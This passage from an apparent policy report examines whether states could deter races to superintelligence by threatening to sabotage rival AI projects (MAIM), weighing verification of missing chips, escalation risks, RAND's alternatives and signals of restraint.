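There isn't always time for every step. Thirty days is less than 1% of the ten-year window that the AI Futures Project estimates for a small covert project, but it is 8% of the 12-month window at the start of Gan's hypothetical pause and 17% of the window two years later. The response would also have to start much further down the table if 300,000 chips were missing instead of 3,000, because 300,000 chips could complete a training run 300 times the MIRI limit in those 30 days.

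A cheater might respond by keeping every gap small. Four gaps of 3,000 chips a year, each with a plausible excuse, would add up to 12,000 missing chips. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total of chips they never found, even after accepting an explanation for each gap.

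## Deterrence by threat of sabotage, without a treaty

The MIRI draft would let a government sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project if it had credible evidence of a violation. Some strategists think governments would make that threat even without a treaty, and that the threat alone could stop the United States and China from racing to superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state to hold back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals could disable the project before it finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

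The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, the rival acts before the project succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

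### Four things that have to go right

MAIM is based on the belief that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. If so, the rivals have a strong motive to stop any state from gaining that control. For the threat of sabotage to deter, they must be able to detect the project in time, recognise that it has crossed a line, and disable it, more than once if its owner rebuilds. They must also be willing to face the consequences.

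A weakness in any of these weakens the whole threat. If each had an independent 75% chance of going right, the chance of all four going right would be 31.6%, just short of the 31.8% needed in Gan's example.

Even that threshold may be too low, because it assumes that a cheater who fails ends up in an open race. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If the losses were exactly equal, the state would lose nothing by trying, and nothing short of certain sabotage would deter it. If a failed attempt also wasted 0.6 on development, the difference between developing and pausing in Gan's example, deterrence would require a 54% chance of sabotage. Each of the four conditions would then need about an 86% chance of being met.

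Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its rivals could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They also doubt that a state would persist if it expected its rivals to keep escalating.

### Can rivals see the project?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that threats of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Governments can watch chips and data centres, but new algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

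Arnold writes that a government might miss a breakthrough and respond too late, or might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud computing service. Closer spying could make both mistakes less likely, but the same spies could steal the technology they were sent to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM includes inspections and other ways to improve visibility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states could increase both their visibility into rival projects and their ability to sabotage them.

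This reply is only partly convincing. A government that overestimates its rival's progress might waste money in an ordinary race, but under MAIM the same mistake could lead it to attack.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors would set the threshold for sabotage at an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this threshold is too late and too vague. AI already helps with research, and its share of the work can rise gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign governments know less than developers.

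Abecassis also disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about how fast a recursion would happen. Abecassis says it might finish before anybody could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals enough time to act. Nobody has observed a recursion, so neither side can settle this with data.

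Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. But the absence of such an attack, like a lack of treaty complaints, is weak evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway. A blackout would also be sudden and obvious, while a company could automate its research gradually without anyone outside noticing.

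Inspections would make it easier to tell whether a state has crossed the line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need a credible threat to get inspectors in, but it can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see without them. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would treat this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with the spying they already do and add inspections later.

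Abecassis prefers an earlier line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. He later helped write the MIRI draft, which puts its limits there. Hendrycks and Khoja don't reject an earlier line, and say inspections could help states commit to one.

### Can sabotage stop a project, or only delay it?

Modern AI development looks vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point to huge data centres that would be hard to put underground, poor security at most laboratories, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

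Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers keep saved copies of their models and can replace damaged equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, where people play the two governments, he has often seen both sides secretly sabotage each other and keep advancing, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

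Suppose a project has 12 months of work left and a rival attacks it every four months. Each attack has an 80% chance of wiping out the previous four months' progress. The project would still finish, but it would take five years on average.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better. A four-year delay would be a failure if MAIM had to prevent superintelligence permanently, but on their view sabotage gives states time to negotiate something like a treaty, and that time is wasted if nobody negotiates one.

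### Would a government accept the escalation?

An attack on a data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also see AI training as normal business for now, and would see a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

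The RAND critics called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the sabotage is self-defence, because the bid for dominance is the real aggression. They expect attitudes to change once governments understand the danger. They propose that states start with small, deniable interference and escalate in steps, to give a rival chances to stop.

Governments may instead try to deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for an attack, protects its AI sites and makes its progress hard to judge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals AI models or attacks American AI infrastructure. It calls the lack of such commitments a significant gap. If such deterrence worked, China would find it harder to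 threaten American projects, and the vulnerability would no longer be mutual.

Stronger defences could also leave only the most dangerous means of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage.

### Hidden projects and wrongly suspected ones

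Concealment helps violators under MAIM because rivals can't object to or attack a project they don't know about. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread across many sites as ways to hide one. In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM agreed that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make it less stable than MAD. The commenter thought these weren't problems yet, because leading data centres were few and badly secured, but that states would eventually have to deal with them. The commenter suggested threatening any large underground data centre while it was still under construction.

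A state that isn't seeking dominance also has reason to hide, because its ordinary data centres could become targets. Arnold expects governments to understate their progress to avoid sabotage. Their rivals will then trust their statements less, including the true ones.

In Patell and Guest's model of preventive war, a government attacks when it puts the chance of domination by its rival above c/V, where c is the harm from war and V is the harm from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the government attacks when it puts that chance above 10%.

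In the earlier example, an unexplained shortfall of 3,000 chips raised the probability of cheating from 5% to 14%. That many chips couldn't give anyone dominance. But if there were a 14% chance that a rival was running a project that could, this rule would justify an attack, even though there would be an 86% chance that the rival was innocent.

The rule assumes that the attack works. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing domination, the threshold would double to 20%. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore weaken deterrence, but they also make attacks on innocent states less likely.

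The danger to innocent states has a precedent outside AI. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over banned weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### RAND's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr repeats that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

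He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence about the other, keep up in AI, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two other RAND researchers, similarly relies on making the AI industry and the country more resilient.

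Mazarr's argument depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete superiority. But Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep.

Chinese officials don't seem alarmed about superintelligence yet. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If China's government doesn't expect superintelligence to decide that competition, it has little reason to threaten war over it.

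His plan would also make verification harder. It includes hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in one attack, but this would make the infrastructure much harder to count through inspections or satellite images.

### Can the leading state reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest describe a strategy for the leading state, which they call restraint. If the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, it could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival.

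In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. The leader first sends a signal. The rival then either attacks, which harms both sides, or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Only an aggressive leader benefits from exploiting it.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Would it hold back an aggressive leader? |
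|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public promise | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit held abroad | At once, with a refund for restraint | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

Suppose an aggressive leader values domination at 100 and would lose 20 in a war. If the penalty for breaking a promise were 30, the leader would still gain 70 by breaking it, so the penalty has to reach 100. Spending money up front doesn't show that a leader is restrained, because an aggressive leader would be willing to spend more. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then dominate.

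The signals that work mostly do so by making domination unprofitable for both aggressive and non-aggressive leaders, without revealing which kind sent them. In the tied-hands version, the two kinds would behave differently only if an aggressive leader preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused.

Penalties large enough to make a country keep its promises are hard to find. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a country with overwhelming power could ignore foreign criticism. Losing a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host country could destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

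A leader's intentions may also change. Patell and Guest use the c/V rule to show that a rival may attack even a restrained leader if it thinks an aggressive one could follow. If the threshold is 10%, two changes of leadership with a 6% risk each would together exceed it, with a combined risk of nearly 12%. As written, though, this result seems to require that the aggressive successor value domination even more than an aggressive current leader would, because otherwise a penalty large enough to hold back that leader would also hold back the successor.

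They also consider making domination impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help with it. The rival would then have to check every powerful AI system it knew about and be confident that there were no others. This would probably require tracking large amounts of compute to rule out secret data centres, so restraint has the same problem of undeclared compute as a treaty.

In the hardest case, the rival is certain that the United States alone will gain the advantage and would want to use it. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would then be difficult, though perhaps possible with a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They think real rivals would be less certain, which could make reassurance much easier. For example, a rival might see a 40% chance that the United States would exploit an overwhelming advantage if it had one, and might attack if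 the overall risk of exploitation exceeded 10%. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the advantage, reassurance has to lower the 40% to 10%. If the rival sees only a 30% chance that the United States will gain it, lowering the 40% to 33% is enough.

### What the threat can't do alone

All of this is strategic argument and analogy, supported by simple models and a few tabletop exercises. None of these works identifies a state that gave up an AI project because a rival threatened to sabotage it. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree even about how likely preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near one extreme and another group at RAND near the other.

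Iran is the closest case to a real test of this kind of deterrence, and it isn't encouraging. Iran enriched uranium to 60% despite years of threats of attack from Israel and the United States. When they attacked in 2025, inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike China or the United States.

The threat of sabotage looks much more useful as support for a treaty than as a replacement for one. Deterrence requires a state to believe that it will be left alone if it complies, and it can't be sure of that without an agreement on what is allowed. A treaty would also give a suspicious government a step to take before attacking, such as asking for an explanation. In the missing-chips example, a convincing explanation would lower the government's estimate of the probability of cheating from 14% to about 4%, well below the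 10% at which it would attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable ones include verification, and they describe the threat as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. They therefore disagree with supporters of a treaty largely about whether the threat or the treaty should come first.

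Sabotage could fill one gap in a treaty. In the more dangerous of Gan's scenarios, the threat to restart AI development isn't credible for the first six months. A government might be more willing to disable a secret project than to restart development if it thought sabotage was less dangerous than a race.

But the threat would also make a treaty harder to run. A register of data centres could be used as a list of targets, so governments that feared attack would want to leave sites off it or protect them heavily. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. To rely on that restraint, each government would need to know that its rivals were leaving their sites exposed too. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missile defences and dealt with it by signing the ABM Treaty.
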